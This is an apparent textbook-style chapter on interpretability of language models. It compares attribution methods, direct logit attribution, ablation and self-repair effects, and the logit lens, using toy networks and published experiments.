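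You and colleagues compared attribution methods against leave-one-out on BERT, an older model that they trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. On short excerpts, the correlation with leave-one-out was 0.52 for CP-LRP, 0.22 for AttnLRP and −0.05 for integrated gradients. On full-length reviews, the two LRP versions were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. Both did better than leave-one-out when the researchers removed many words in order of importance, perhaps because leave-one-out gives too little importance to words that duplicate each other.

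### Reproducing the output almost exactly

None of these difficulties would matter much if the problem were only inaccurate shares. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, shows that it is possible to remove the inaccuracy almost entirely. Golden ran a model on a prompt and then froze the normalization scales, the nonlinear part of each MLP activation and the attention weights at their values from that run. What remains is linear in the embeddings, so the model's output vector is

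y = J₁x₁ + J₂x₂ + … + Jₖxₖ

with one matrix for each input token. In Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, the typical error was about a millionth of the spread of the output's values at 32-bit precision. Golden applied the method to models of up to 70 billion parameters. Multiplying each term by a word's unembedding vector then divides that word's logit among the input tokens with practically nothing left over.

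The matrices reproduce the output only for that exact prompt, and they fail even for inputs close to it. For example, freezing one factor of x² at x = 3 gives the function 3x, which correctly returns 9 at x = 3 but returns 12 instead of 16 at x = 4. The 3 alone isn't enough to tell that the rule was to square. For any non-zero input x and any output y, the matrix yxᵀ/(x·x) maps x to y, and anyone can write it down without looking inside the model, so matching the output at one input is no evidence of having found the algorithm.

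Golden's matrices contain more than that because they come from the model's own weights. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Golden converted the matrices' main directions into words and found many related to bridges and local geography, particularly the Golden Gate Bridge, which the prompt does not name. This hints at a concept absent from the input, but the evidence comes from interpreting directions inside the matrices, not from the tokens' shares. "Golden" would also be a natural next word, so the directions may reflect a possible output rather than an intermediate step. The method also takes the attention weights as given, as direct logit attribution does.

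### The impossibility theorems

Some attribution methods can fail even at questions that have nothing to do with internal steps. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider someone who uses a feature's share to infer how the output would respond if that feature changed a little. Their main theorem applies under four conditions:

- The method is complete.
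- The method is linear, in the sense that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the share it would get if its function were the whole model.
- The baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood of the input that the person is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere.

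Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular version of Shapley values, meet the first two conditions, and moderately large neural networks meet the last.

An invented example with one feature illustrates the idea of the proof. The input is x = 1 and the baseline is 0. Model A is f(x) = x. Model B rises from 0 at the baseline to 1.2 at x = 0.8, then falls with a slope of −1, reaching 1 at x = 1. Both outputs go from 0 to 1 between the baseline and the input, so completeness requires a share of 1 in both models. But a slight increase in x from the input raises the output of A and lowers the output of B. The share reflects the total change in output from the baseline to the input, while the question is only about how the output changes near the input. Linearity extends the construction to models with many features.

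The theorem is that no test based on the share alone can reliably tell two such behaviours apart. If a test is guaranteed to recognize the first with probability p, its guaranteed probability of recognizing the second is at most 1 − p, which is no better than guessing.

This guarantee covers the worst case, and trained networks might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, then used shares to predict whether increasing a feature would increase the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images. The experiments did not include text, and the proof assumes continuous inputs, though Bilodeau and colleagues expect it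 to extend to discrete inputs with enough possible values. For language models, these findings are a good reason not to read a positive share as a prediction of how a different word would change the output.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

Neither result rules out answering a narrower question. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient can perfectly distinguish sensitive from insensitive features if the change to the input is small enough. For larger changes, they recommend defining the task precisely and querying the model directly. In one of their examples, where there is a known limit on how fast the output can change, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a model's dependence on a ten-pixel watermark more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. With a prompt, a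 few runs may be enough. A researcher can edit the prompt and run it again to see whether the model would still answer "8" if the animal built nests instead of spinning webs.

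## Why can a complete account of the logit leave out the steps?

A better method can reduce the errors that come from frozen scales and artificial baselines, but even exactly correct shares can leave out the steps. Two networks can reach the same answer by different steps and still have identical shares. A toy model small enough to check by hand can show this.

### Two networks with the same attribution

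The toy model has no normalization, and its residual stream has five coordinates, labelled "web", "spider", "ant", "8" and "6". The logit of "8" is the number in the "8" coordinate, and likewise for "6". The input can set only the "web" coordinate, which is 1 in this example. Networks A and B both have two layers and differ only in the second layer.

Network A, layer 1: add web to "spider"
Network A, layer 2: add 4 × spider to "8" and 4 × ant to "6"

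Network B, layer 1: add web to "spider"
Network B, layer 2: add 4 × web to "8"

Network A goes from "web" to "spider" and from "spider" to "8". Network B goes straight from "web" to "8". It also writes "spider", but nothing in the network uses it.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Final stream (web, spider, ant, 8, 6) | 1, 1, 0, 4, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 4, 0 |
| Direct share of layer 1 in "8" | 0 | 0 |
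| Direct share of layer 2 in "8" | 4 | 4 |
| Gradient of the logit of "8" with respect to the input | 4 | 4 |
| Logit of "8" when layer 1 writes nothing | 0 | 4 |
| Answer when layer 1 writes "ant" instead of "spider" | "6" | "8" |

The first four rows describe an ordinary run and are the same for both networks. The last two rows come from interventions. Removing layer 1 leaves network A with nothing to turn into an answer, while network B works as before. Replacing "spider" with "ant" makes network A give the number of legs on an ant.

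Input attribution cannot distinguish the networks either. The logit of "8" is 4 × web for every input in both networks, so integrated gradients with a baseline of zero attributes all 4 to the input in each. Sundararajan and colleagues wanted networks that compute the same function to get the same attributions, because training can reach the same function with different parameters depending on where it starts. Even someone who could read every value in the stream perfectly would find "spider" in both networks.

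### What the shares leave out

Layer 1 gets no direct credit because its output lies along the "spider" direction, at right angles to "8". Later layers must be able to detect an intermediate concept's direction to use it, but that direction need not resemble the answer's. In a real model the two directions might overlap a little, but layer 1's share still wouldn't show whether the network uses its output. If the unembedding vector for "8" also gave "spider" a weight of 0.1, layer 1 would get a share of 0.1 in both networks, including the one that never uses its output.

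Oskin (2026) acknowledges in *Through the Looking Glass* that his method, which ranks components by their direct contributions, leaves out any component that influences the answer only through later components. This happens even when the model could not make the prediction without that component.

The sum also leaves out the order of the steps, since 0 + 4 and 4 + 0 are equal. Labeling each term with its layer rules out some dependencies, because layer 2 cannot feed layer 1. But layer 1 also comes first in network B, where it contributes nothing to the answer. A layer's position shows which dependencies are possible, but the toy networks differ in which dependencies they actually have.

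Those dependencies are in the weights layer 2 uses to read the stream. Direct logit attribution (DLA) uses only the vector that layer 2 wrote, not these weights. Oskin calls the list of direct contributions "a complete account of the logit, given the activations". Oskin also compares the list to a star in which each component connects only to the output, and this star is the same for networks A and B.

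Steps at earlier tokens are even harder to see. Suppose layer 1 of network A produces "spider" at the position of "webs", and an attention head then copies it to the last position, where layer 2 turns it into "8". The head gets a share of 0, layer 2 gets 4, and layer 1 is no longer in the list.

### Total effects do not add up

Crediting each layer with its total effect can give a sum larger than the logit. A layer's total effect is the change in the logit when the layer writes nothing and everything after it can respond. In network A, removing either layer 1 or layer 2 lowers the logit from 4 to 0, so each layer has a total effect of 4 and the two add up to 8. In a chain of ten layers with the same logit, where each layer depended on the one before, the total effects would add up to 40.

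This one example is enough to show that no method can guarantee both that its shares add up to the output and that each share equals the component's total effect.

Both toy networks are linear, so nonlinearity does not explain why the account leaves out the steps. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that five attribution methods, including gradient × input and integrated gradients, match the effect of removing every possible group of inputs only when the model behaves linearly. That result is about inputs, which act in parallel, so their separate effects add in a linear model. But the layers of network A act in sequence. Once layer 1 is removed, layer 2 contributes nothing, so removing it as well has no further effect on the logit.

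*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) gives a formula for what happens when a researcher patches several components at once. The joint effect equals the sum of the separate effects plus interaction terms. If both layers are patched with their outputs from a run where web = 0, the formula gives

Network A: 4 = 4 + 4 − 4
Network B: 4 = 0 + 4 + 0

The −4 reflects the dependence between the layers of network A and can't be assigned to either layer alone. It is not proof that one layer fed the other, because two components working side by side would produce the same −4 if a later layer multiplied their outputs.

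Total effects can also add up to too little. If two components duplicate each other, as "dull" and "boring" did in the film review, removing either one may change nothing. A component's total effect can also be smaller than its direct effect. In a two-line model from McGrath and colleagues, one component writes x and a later one writes −x in response, so the first has a direct effect of x and a total effect of zero. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), a study of a 70-billion-parameter model, points out that the indirect effect could in theory give the total effect the opposite sign from the direct effect.

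One way around the conflict is to give credit to the links between parts instead of the parts. *Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) developed this idea for input variables that influence each other. Its example is a model that predicts whether a pavement is slippery. The season affects the rain and the sprinkler, which in turn affect how wet the pavement is. Some methods give the season no credit because it acts only through the other variables. Others give it all the credit and the sprinkler none. A third approach divides the credit among the variables, so a variable loses credit just because its consequences are also inputs.

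In *Shapley Flow*, the credits on the links add up to the change in output across every boundary between earlier and later parts of the graph. The same bookkeeping works for the toy networks:

Network A: web —4→ layer 1 —4→ layer 2 —4→ "8"
Network B: web —4→ layer 2 —4→ "8"

All other links get zero. The steps are now visible, and any line that separates the input from the output crosses links that total exactly 4. But the links no longer form a single list that adds up to the logit. Adding all the links in network A would count the same 4 three times.

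Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, make a similar trade inside a neural network. Their measure, conductance, is the part of the integrated gradients credit that flows through a hidden unit y:

conductance of y = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) × (∂y/∂xᵢ) dα

As in integrated gradients, F is the output, x is the input and x′ is the baseline. Just after layer 1 in network A, the "spider" coordinate has a conductance of 1 × 4 × 1 = 4 and the "web" coordinate has a conductance of 0. In network B the two values are reversed, so conductance distinguishes the networks. At any one depth, the conductances add up to the change in output, provided the researcher counts the whole stream so that nothing bypasses the units. Adding conductances from different depths counts the same credit more than once.

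Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on an image classifier with 5,484 filters, which are groups of neurons that detect the same pattern in different places. Removing an average of 3.7 high-conductance filters was enough to change the predicted label.

### Working backwards from the answer

DLA correctly identifies layer 2 as the layer that writes the answer in both toy networks, which tells us something about the computation. McGrath and colleagues observe that every change in the logits eventually happens through a direct effect. If we set normalization aside, a component that influences the prediction must therefore either write to the logit itself or act through another component that does. The direct contributors are thus a good place to start looking for earlier components. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* uses direct effects to look for the last components of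 a circuit.

Repeating the calculation for the value that layer 2 read distinguishes the two networks, which the first attribution could not do. In network A, layer 2 read a 1 from the "spider" coordinate, and all of it came from layer 1. In network B, layer 2 read a 1 from the "web" coordinate, and all of it came from the input embedding. A third attribution, applied to what layer 1 read in network A, completes the chain by tracing it back to "web".

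For a neuron in an MLP block, the new calculation is almost the same as DLA. If r is the vector of weights with which the neuron reads the stream, then, ignoring normalization,

share of component c in the neuron's input = r · c

The reading vector r replaces the unembedding vector. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes a general version of this procedure, which starts at the end of a path, computes how much the last component contributed to the target, derives a new target vector for that component's input, and moves back one component.

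Each step has a new target with its own total, so the shares at the second step are shares of a neuron's input, not of the logit. The researcher also has to choose which components to follow. Following an attention head means following its query, keys and values.

An ordinary gradient between two distant parts would not isolate the direct link between them, because it includes every route. In network A, the gradient of layer 2's output with respect to "web" is 4, although layer 2 never reads "web". *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) avoids this by stopping the gradient at every part other than the source. This leaves only the direct link, which would be 0 in network A and 4 in network B. The method then multiplies this link by the strength of the source's activation.

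Repeated attribution also works, at least in part, in real language models. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) tested a version of it on GPT-2 Small, using the task of completing "John gave a bottle of milk to". Their method, UNPACK, starts from the direct shares and passes the credit back through the model using a single run. It can start from any component instead of the logit. When the researchers started from the name movers and followed those heads' queries, the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from "John", appeared for all 100 prompts, with a median rank of first. When the researchers followed the keys instead, the S-inhibition heads appeared in only 48% of cases, with a median rank of tenth.

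UNPACK then followed the values of the S-inhibition heads one step further back and found the duplicate-token heads in 95% of cases, even though those heads have no direct share. This agrees with earlier path patching experiments, which is impressive for a method that changes nothing in the model. But Chen and colleagues already knew the circuit and chose their starting points from it. They also ranked only heads above the first layer. Components in the first layer received high credit on every prompt, even when the researchers had removed the task from the prompt, so a large share in a backward trace can be a poor guide to what matters for the task.

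Oskin traced the sources without starting from a known circuit, in a 12-layer model that he trained using the GPT-2 Small design. He counted each neuron and each attention-head channel as a component, for a total of 46,080. On a typical prediction, 53 components accounted for 90% of the net direct contribution to the logit. He then found the components that supplied 90% of each neuron's input, and did the same for every neuron this added. The set grew to 336 components and eventually stopped growing at 736, or 1.6% of the model's components.

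Removal experiments gave evidence that the links were causal. Removing a neuron's eight strongest sources cut its activation to 34% of the original, while removing eight random upstream components barely changed it.

In one of Oskin's examples, a sentence about a second Brexit referendum breaks off at "is looking more and more", and the model continues it with "likely". The prediction depended partly on a neuron in layer 8 (counting from zero) that responds to "more", "very" and "most". That neuron's three strongest sources were neurons in layer 0 that write in the direction of such words. Even this short chain gives a plausible reason for "likely" that the neuron's direct contribution to the logit could not give alone.

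Oskin's chains stop at attention, however. A channel of an attention head can appear as a source, but he does not trace what produced the value it copied, because that would require tracing a second graph at an earlier token. Between a third and three fifths of the components in a finished graph were attention channels. If a model worked out "spider" at the position of "webs", the trace would end at the head that copied it from there. UNPACK follows heads to other positions, but it divides the credit equally among queries, keys and values by convention, without measuring their shares in the model.

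A graph of sources is not necessarily a better account of what produces the answer than the direct ranking. Oskin kept only the components in each graph, about 736 of them, replaced everything else, and checked whether the model still predicted the same token. It did in 60% of 150 cases, compared with 65% when he kept the same number of components from the top of the direct ranking. The gap was wider in the original GPT-2, with 65% for the graph and 87% for the direct ranking. He explains that the test favours components that write towards the answer, while many of the components in the graph are sources for those components. The result is therefore weak evidence against the links themselves, but it shows that following them back may not yield a set of components that can produce the answer alone.

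The information that components pass along a chain also has no labels. The toy model's coordinates are labeled, but a real neuron's reading vector is only a list of numbers. Translating it into words with the unembedding can give badly wrong results in the middle layers of a model. Oskin used the unembedding to decode what one component wrote, and a table of token vectors from the next component's layer to decode what that component read. The correlation between the two was −0.02. When he used the second table for both, the correlation over the same links was 0.28.

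## How far do direct contributions and causal importance differ in real models?

In the toy networks, a layer's direct share of the logit could differ from its total effect. To measure how much the two differ in trained models, researchers compare each component's direct share in an ordinary run with the change in the logit when they ablate it. Ablation removes the component's own contribution and may also disrupt later components that depend on it, but the resulting change is not necessarily larger than the direct share.

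### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues compared direct contributions with the effects of ablation in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For every attention layer and MLP block, they calculated the direct contribution to the logit of the model's most likely next token. They then ablated each one by replacing its output with its output on another prompt, repeated this for 15 prompts, and averaged the results.

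Direct contribution and total effect correlated poorly in all but the late layers. For most prompts and layers, the direct contribution was larger than the total effect, contrary to what the researchers expected. The early layers, however, had large total effects but almost no direct contribution.

To find out why, McGrath and colleagues recalculated the shares of the later layers after each ablation. In one example, when they ablated attention layer 18, the share of attention layer 20 rose substantially, while those of the other attention layers barely changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. The late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the leading token, also lowered it less once the attention layer that supported the token was ablated.

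In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit between an attention layer's direct effect and the response of later layers explained 92% of the variance. Repair on this scale can easily change how layers rank. If a layer contributes 2 to the logit and later layers restore 70% of that, ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.6. Judged by ablation, it looks less important than a layer that contributes 1 and gets no repair.

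If layer 20 takes over only when layer 18 is missing, layer 18's share fairly describes the ordinary run, and ablation understates what the layer did. But if an MLP block was already cancelling part of layer 18's contribution, the share overstates what the layer added to the final score.

Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 Small and suspected that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, caused them. The Chinchilla model shows the same behaviour but was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

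### Self-repair in single heads

Ablating a whole attention layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated one head at a time on ordinary text. Their main test used Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, and a million tokens from its training data. They defined

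self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the right token's logit after the ablation and ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for many later heads across several model families. It was partial on average but varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. One head in Pythia-410M had large direct effects on some tokens, but these had no clear relation to the effect of ablating it.

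Even heads in the last layer showed repair, though in Pythia models only the final normalization follows them, because each layer's attention heads and MLP block work in parallel. As with head A in the earlier worked example, removing a head can shorten the stream, and the normalization then enlarges every remaining contribution. Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and the other contributions grow by 2% when it is removed. The remaining 14.5 becomes 14.79, so the logit falls by only 0.21, less than half of the head's contribution.

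Rushing and Nanda roughly estimated that rescaling offsets 30% of a head's direct effect on average. This rescaling comes from the same normalization that gave direct logit attribution (DLA) an average error of 49% in GPT-2 Small. Much of the remaining repair came from a few neurons that had been counteracting the head and did so less after it was removed. In Llama-7B, whose MLP blocks have 11,008 neurons each, a single neuron often made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect. The neurons responsible varied with the prompt.

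The amount of repair can also change with training. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) fine-tuned a model to complete "John gave a bottle of milk to". Repair of head 9.9, one of the name movers, grew steadily during fine-tuning and then shifted abruptly.

### Does repair begin with the ablation?

When one component is removed, another may become active in response, or it may have been counteracting the first all along. A single ablation cannot distinguish these cases. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, distinguished them by changing activations gradually. They asked four models of 7–9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, pairing each true statement with a false one that differed in a single detail. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53–57% of the total effect on the verdict.

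The researchers then moved these core neurons between their values on the two statements. They called the position λ. At λ = 1 a neuron has its ordinary value, at λ = −1 it has its value on the opposite statement, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between. They found that the contribution of a typical later neuron followed a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that does not depend on the core neurons, and γ is the strength of their influence. Suppose own is 1 and γ is −3. In the ordinary run the later neuron contributes −2, which counts against the verdict. At λ = 0 it contributes 1, and at λ = −1 it contributes 4. γ is the same in all three cases, though someone who saw only the ordinary run and one ablation might think the neuron had changed its behavior to compensate for the ablation.

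The team tested 81 later neurons and other directions, and 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights like the one in the example, and 16 reinforced the core neurons. The lines also predicted the results at intermediate values of λ that the team had left out of the fit, with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. On the milk-prompt task in GPT-2 Small, seven of ten heads followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights.

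This is good evidence that much of what looks like repair is already present in the ordinary run. But the team chose the 81 directions because they write words related to truth or falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold elsewhere. The straight line also covers only the range between the two natural values, where many smooth curves would look nearly straight.

Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response to rescaling, far below the 30% that Rushing and Nanda estimated. The estimates may differ because the teams measured different things. Changing one or two neurons probably alters the stream's length less than removing a whole head, and rescaling changes a small difference between logits less than it changes one large logit.

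*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) also found that removing some heads weakened existing opposition from others. The researchers removed ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, one after another from Pythia-410M. The suppression from heads that suppress copied tokens gradually weakened and was almost gone by the tenth removal. Backup heads also contributed more. But when the researchers removed the retrieval heads' output only from the backup heads' inputs, the backup heads did not contribute more. Their response to the full ablation must therefore depend on changes that reach them through other components.

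### A contribution and its cancellation

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, studied an extreme case of erasure in a four-layer model called GELU-4L. Elhage and colleagues had suggested that some components clear space in the residual stream by removing what earlier ones wrote. To look for this, Janiak and colleagues measured how much of a component's output b remained in a later stream a:

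projection ratio = (a · b) / ‖b‖²

A ratio of 1 means that all of the output remains along that direction, and 0 means that none does. For head 0.2 (head 2 in layer 0), the ratio stayed near 1 until layer 2 and then dropped close to 0. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 wrote in the opposite direction and together cancelled a median of 90.7% of the output. When the researchers removed head 0.2's output from the value inputs of these six heads, the ratio after layer 2's attention step was 0.91 instead of 0.12. Most of the cancellation therefore depended on the six heads reading head 0.2's output.

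DLA counts what a head writes and what later heads erase as separate contributions. Across predictions on 30 samples of text, the layer-2 heads erased about 61% of head 0.2's share on average. So if DLA assigns 1.0 to head 0.2, it also assigns about −0.61 to the layer-2 heads. The total is correct, but a reader who looks only at head 0.2 will overestimate its net contribution.

One of the paper's misleading prompts is "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the". The model's logit for "bottom" is 1.07 higher than for "top", and DLA attributes a sizeable share of this difference to head 0.2. Janiak and colleagues replaced the head's input with unrelated text 300 times, and its share in favour of "bottom" hardly changed. The same replacement had a large effect on four other heads with high shares on this prompt. Head 0.2's share is therefore not good evidence that the head responds to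 "top" appearing earlier in the prompt.

So head 0.2's output favours "bottom" whether or not the text mentions a cupboard. The researchers chose the word because its unembedding vector lines up with the head's usual output, so the example shows that DLA can mislead in this way but not how often it does. They suggest a check that takes little effort, which is to run the attribution on prompts with different right answers and distrust any share that stays the same.

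### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla 70B

Large models can show a similar gap between the two measures. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* examined how Chinchilla 70B picks the letter A, B, C or D in a multiple-choice test. Using 128 questions, the researchers calculated how much each component directly raised the correct letter's logit relative to the average of the four. Of the model's 5,200 attention heads and MLP blocks, 32 heads and 13 MLP blocks accounted for 80% of the positive direct effects.

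The team then replaced the output of each of the 45 components with its output on a question that had a different answer, and let the change carry through the rest of the model. The total effect tracked the direct effect "only somewhat". The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. The researchers could not fully explain this, but suggested that later parts of the model might reduce overconfidence in an answer, or that mixing activations from two prompts might have unintended effects.

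Head 24.18 showed the reverse pattern, with a total effect far above its direct effect. It carries information from the text of the right answer to the last position, where that information determines which letter other heads copy. Those heads write the letter, so logit attribution assigns the direct effect to them.

When the researchers patched all 45 components together, the model gave the other question's answer with most of its usual accuracy. DLA had therefore found a set of components that could control the output, even though it ranked them unreliably. The comparison also leaves out part of the problem, because it included only components with large direct effects and excluded those that worked almost entirely through others.

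### Successor heads

Direct contribution and causal importance agree better when a component writes the answer directly and later components make little use of its output. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) describes heads that turn an item in a sequence into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "2" into "3". The paper reports such heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

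One study of Pythia-1.4B examined the text on which head 12.0 improved the model's predictions and sorted the improvement by type. It did this separately for the head's direct, indirect and total effects, replacing outputs with those from other text.

| Type of prediction | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next item in a sequence | 33% | 5.8% | 30% |
| Acronym | 11% | 2.7% | 6.5% |
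| Later item in a sequence | 10% | 11% | 11% |
| Copying an earlier token | 11% | 8% | 6.2% |

Each percentage is a share of the improvement in its own column, so the table does not compare the sizes of the three effects. Finding the next item accounts for about the same share of the improvement in the total effect as in the direct effect, and a much smaller share in the indirect effect. This supports the team's conclusion that the head does this mainly by writing to the logits. On 64 prompts with numbered lists, removing head 12.0's direct contribution lowered the right token's logit more than removing any other head's.

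Even here, DLA misses a step. The head depends on the first MLP block to turn a token such as "February" into a representation that includes its place among the months. If "February" comes before the last token in the prompt, the MLP block's output at that position makes no direct contribution to the prediction.

### Rankings in more recent tests

Jantsch and colleagues compared their attribution method with patching for all 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 200 prompts of the John-and-Mary type. The rank correlation was 0.39, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. They say it was low because roughly 900 heads have negligible causal effects, so the order of those heads is mostly noise. This explanation is reasonable if the aim is to find the few heads that matter. But their method propagates attribution back through the layers, so the result doesn't show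 how closely plain DLA agrees with patching.

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) tested a method closer to DLA in two 8-billion-parameter reward models, which score answers during the training of chatbots. A reward model outputs a single score instead of a logit for every token, but the score still splits into one share per component. The average rank correlation between shares and patching effects was −0.256 in one model and −0.027 in the other. Nadaf suggests that a single score leaves more room for redundant routes to compensate for each other. The negative sign may not mean much, because the patching covered only one pair of answers for each type of question. But the lack of a clear positive correlation is still a reason not to treat the shares as measures of causal importance.

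A third comparison measures total effects rather than DLA, although its results seem to count against DLA. In *Explaining the Explainer*, van Breda and Acar (2026) studied a transformer that receives numerical data and writes a formula to fit it. They use "direct logit attribution" to mean patching out one component at a time and measuring the change in the logit. They ranked the components by this change, patched all of them, and then restored them in order of rank until the model worked again.

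For the operator "sin", restoring the first 50 components brought no improvement, and reaching the required accuracy took almost all of the model's components. Yet a search over whole sets found a working circuit of 57 components. This is probably because components depend on or duplicate each other, which is also why total effects need not add up to the logit. Ranking components by their separate total effects can therefore be as poor a way to find a working circuit as ranking them by their direct shares.

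### Is ablation a fair standard?

All these comparisons use ablation as the standard for judging attribution. The argument for this is that ablation tests what happens when the model is changed, while attribution only divides up a completed run. If the model still gives the same answer without a component, that component was not necessary for the answer.

A model may have used a component even when ablating it barely changes the output. When backup heads take over from an ablated name mover, the name mover was still copying the name in the ordinary run. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the component responsible is the one that acts in the intact network or the ones that compensate after ablation. Rushing and Nanda raise the same problem for a component that has a large direct effect but whose ablation is perfectly repaired. The direct share is arguably the right measure for someone who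 wants to know which components wrote the answer, while the total effect is clearly the right one for someone who plans to delete the component.

Ablation can also put the model in a state that no prompt would produce. Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that models had learned to repair themselves, but the part of the repair due to normalization was a side effect of changing the residual stream's norm. Replacing a head's output with zeros distorted the results most. In one case, it often raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been contributing positively to it.

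The scale used by Ahmad and colleagues shows another problem with setting neurons to zero. Suppose a neuron has the value 6 on true statements and 2 on false ones. The neutral point is 4, where λ = 0. Setting the neuron to zero puts it at λ = −2, twice as far from the neutral point as its value on false statements. This sends an exaggerated signal that the statement is false instead of removing the information about truth.

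Replacing a component's output with its output from another prompt avoids such unnatural values, but may not remove the information the ablation is meant to remove. van Breda and Acar patched every component of their model and checked whether "sin" was still among its three most likely operators. "sin" never stayed in the top three when they used average activations. It stayed there in 24% of cases when the activations came from formulas that used other operators, and in 70% when they came from formulas that used "cos", the most closely related operator. If an ablation leaves this much of the signal in place, many necessary components will look unnecessary.

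Researchers sometimes have a good reason to prefer attribution, which measures the last step separately. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) looks for the heads that resolve contradictions between examples in a prompt. Patching in activations from a prompt without the contradiction removes the conflict, so heads that merely detect it look as if they resolve it. The paper therefore uses direct contributions to find the heads that push towards an answer. The detecting heads still matter, because the conflict would not reach the resolving heads without them.

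Rushing and Nanda worry less about repair in the search for circuits, where researchers mostly need to know whether a component matters, not exactly how much. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so partial repair will rarely hide them. To limit the distortion, they suggest replacing outputs with values other than zero, freezing the normalization scale, or changing a component's output only along selected routes. But freezing the scale and changing the output only along the direct route to the logit measures the same direct effect as DLA.

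## What does reading each layer as a prediction show?

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* (2020), lists the words a model would favour if it stopped at an intermediate layer. It does this by treating the residual stream at that layer as if it were the final one. Unlike direct logit attribution (DLA), it doesn't require the researcher to choose a word beforehand.

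### Stopping the model early

To apply the lens after layer ℓ, a researcher runs the model once and saves the stream hℓ at one position. The researcher then applies the final normalization and the unembedding, which normally act only on the last layer's output:

lens logit of y after layer ℓ = w(y) · hℓ / σ(hℓ)

Here w(y) is the same vector that DLA uses, and the softmax again gives probabilities. Repeating the calculation at every layer gives a series of predictions, which researchers often display as a grid showing the top word for each layer and position.

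nostalgebraist tried this on a version of GPT-2 with 48 layers. The first layers gave either nonsense or shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech, and later layers came steadily closer to the final prediction. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early guess was "oreceptor", and later layers settled on "oregressive". After "model with 175", the lens first gave "million" and then a comma, although the real text continued with "billion".

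Nothing in training requires the unembedding to produce sensible predictions from the middle layers, so it is a little surprising that it does. nostalgebraist suggests two reasons. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so information tends to keep its format unless there is a reason to change it. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours spreading a change over many small steps. Neither reason guarantees that the lens will work. A model could do the same computation while rotating its vectors at every layer, and the lens would then produce nonsense.

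Even in GPT-2, the lens missed some information. One test text used the phrase "when people say plasma" and later repeated it up to "say". The model correctly predicted "plasma", but the word became the lens's top prediction only in the very last layers. The model must have kept enough information about the first "plasma" to copy it, but the lens at the final position showed little sign of it before those layers.

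### A running total of direct contributions

The lens and DLA are closely related. The stream after layer ℓ is the sum of the embedding and every output up to that layer, so

lens logit of y after layer ℓ = (w(y) · e + w(y) · a₁ + w(y) · m₁ + … + w(y) · mℓ) / σ(hℓ)

DLA uses the same dot products but divides them by σ(h), the scale of the final stream. Therefore

lens logit of y after layer ℓ = (σ(h) / σ(hℓ)) × (sum of the direct shares up to layer ℓ)

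LayerNorm's learned offset also adds the same fixed amount to a token's logit at every layer. After the last layer, the two scales are equal, and the lens gives the model's actual logit.

In the earlier worked example, the embedding and two heads contributed 0.4, 3.0 and −1.0 to the difference between "8" and "6" before scaling. These add up to 2.4, and dividing by the final scale of 2 gives a total share of 1.2. Suppose the MLP block comes after both heads and the scale just before it is 1.5. The lens at that point gives 2.4 / 1.5 = 1.6, which is 1.2 × 2 / 1.5.

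With RMSNorm, the ratio of the scales is the same for every token, so it changes the probabilities the lens gives tokens at a given layer but not their ranking. The stream usually grows with depth, so the ratio is usually larger than 1 and the lens gives its top token a higher probability than the running total of shares would.

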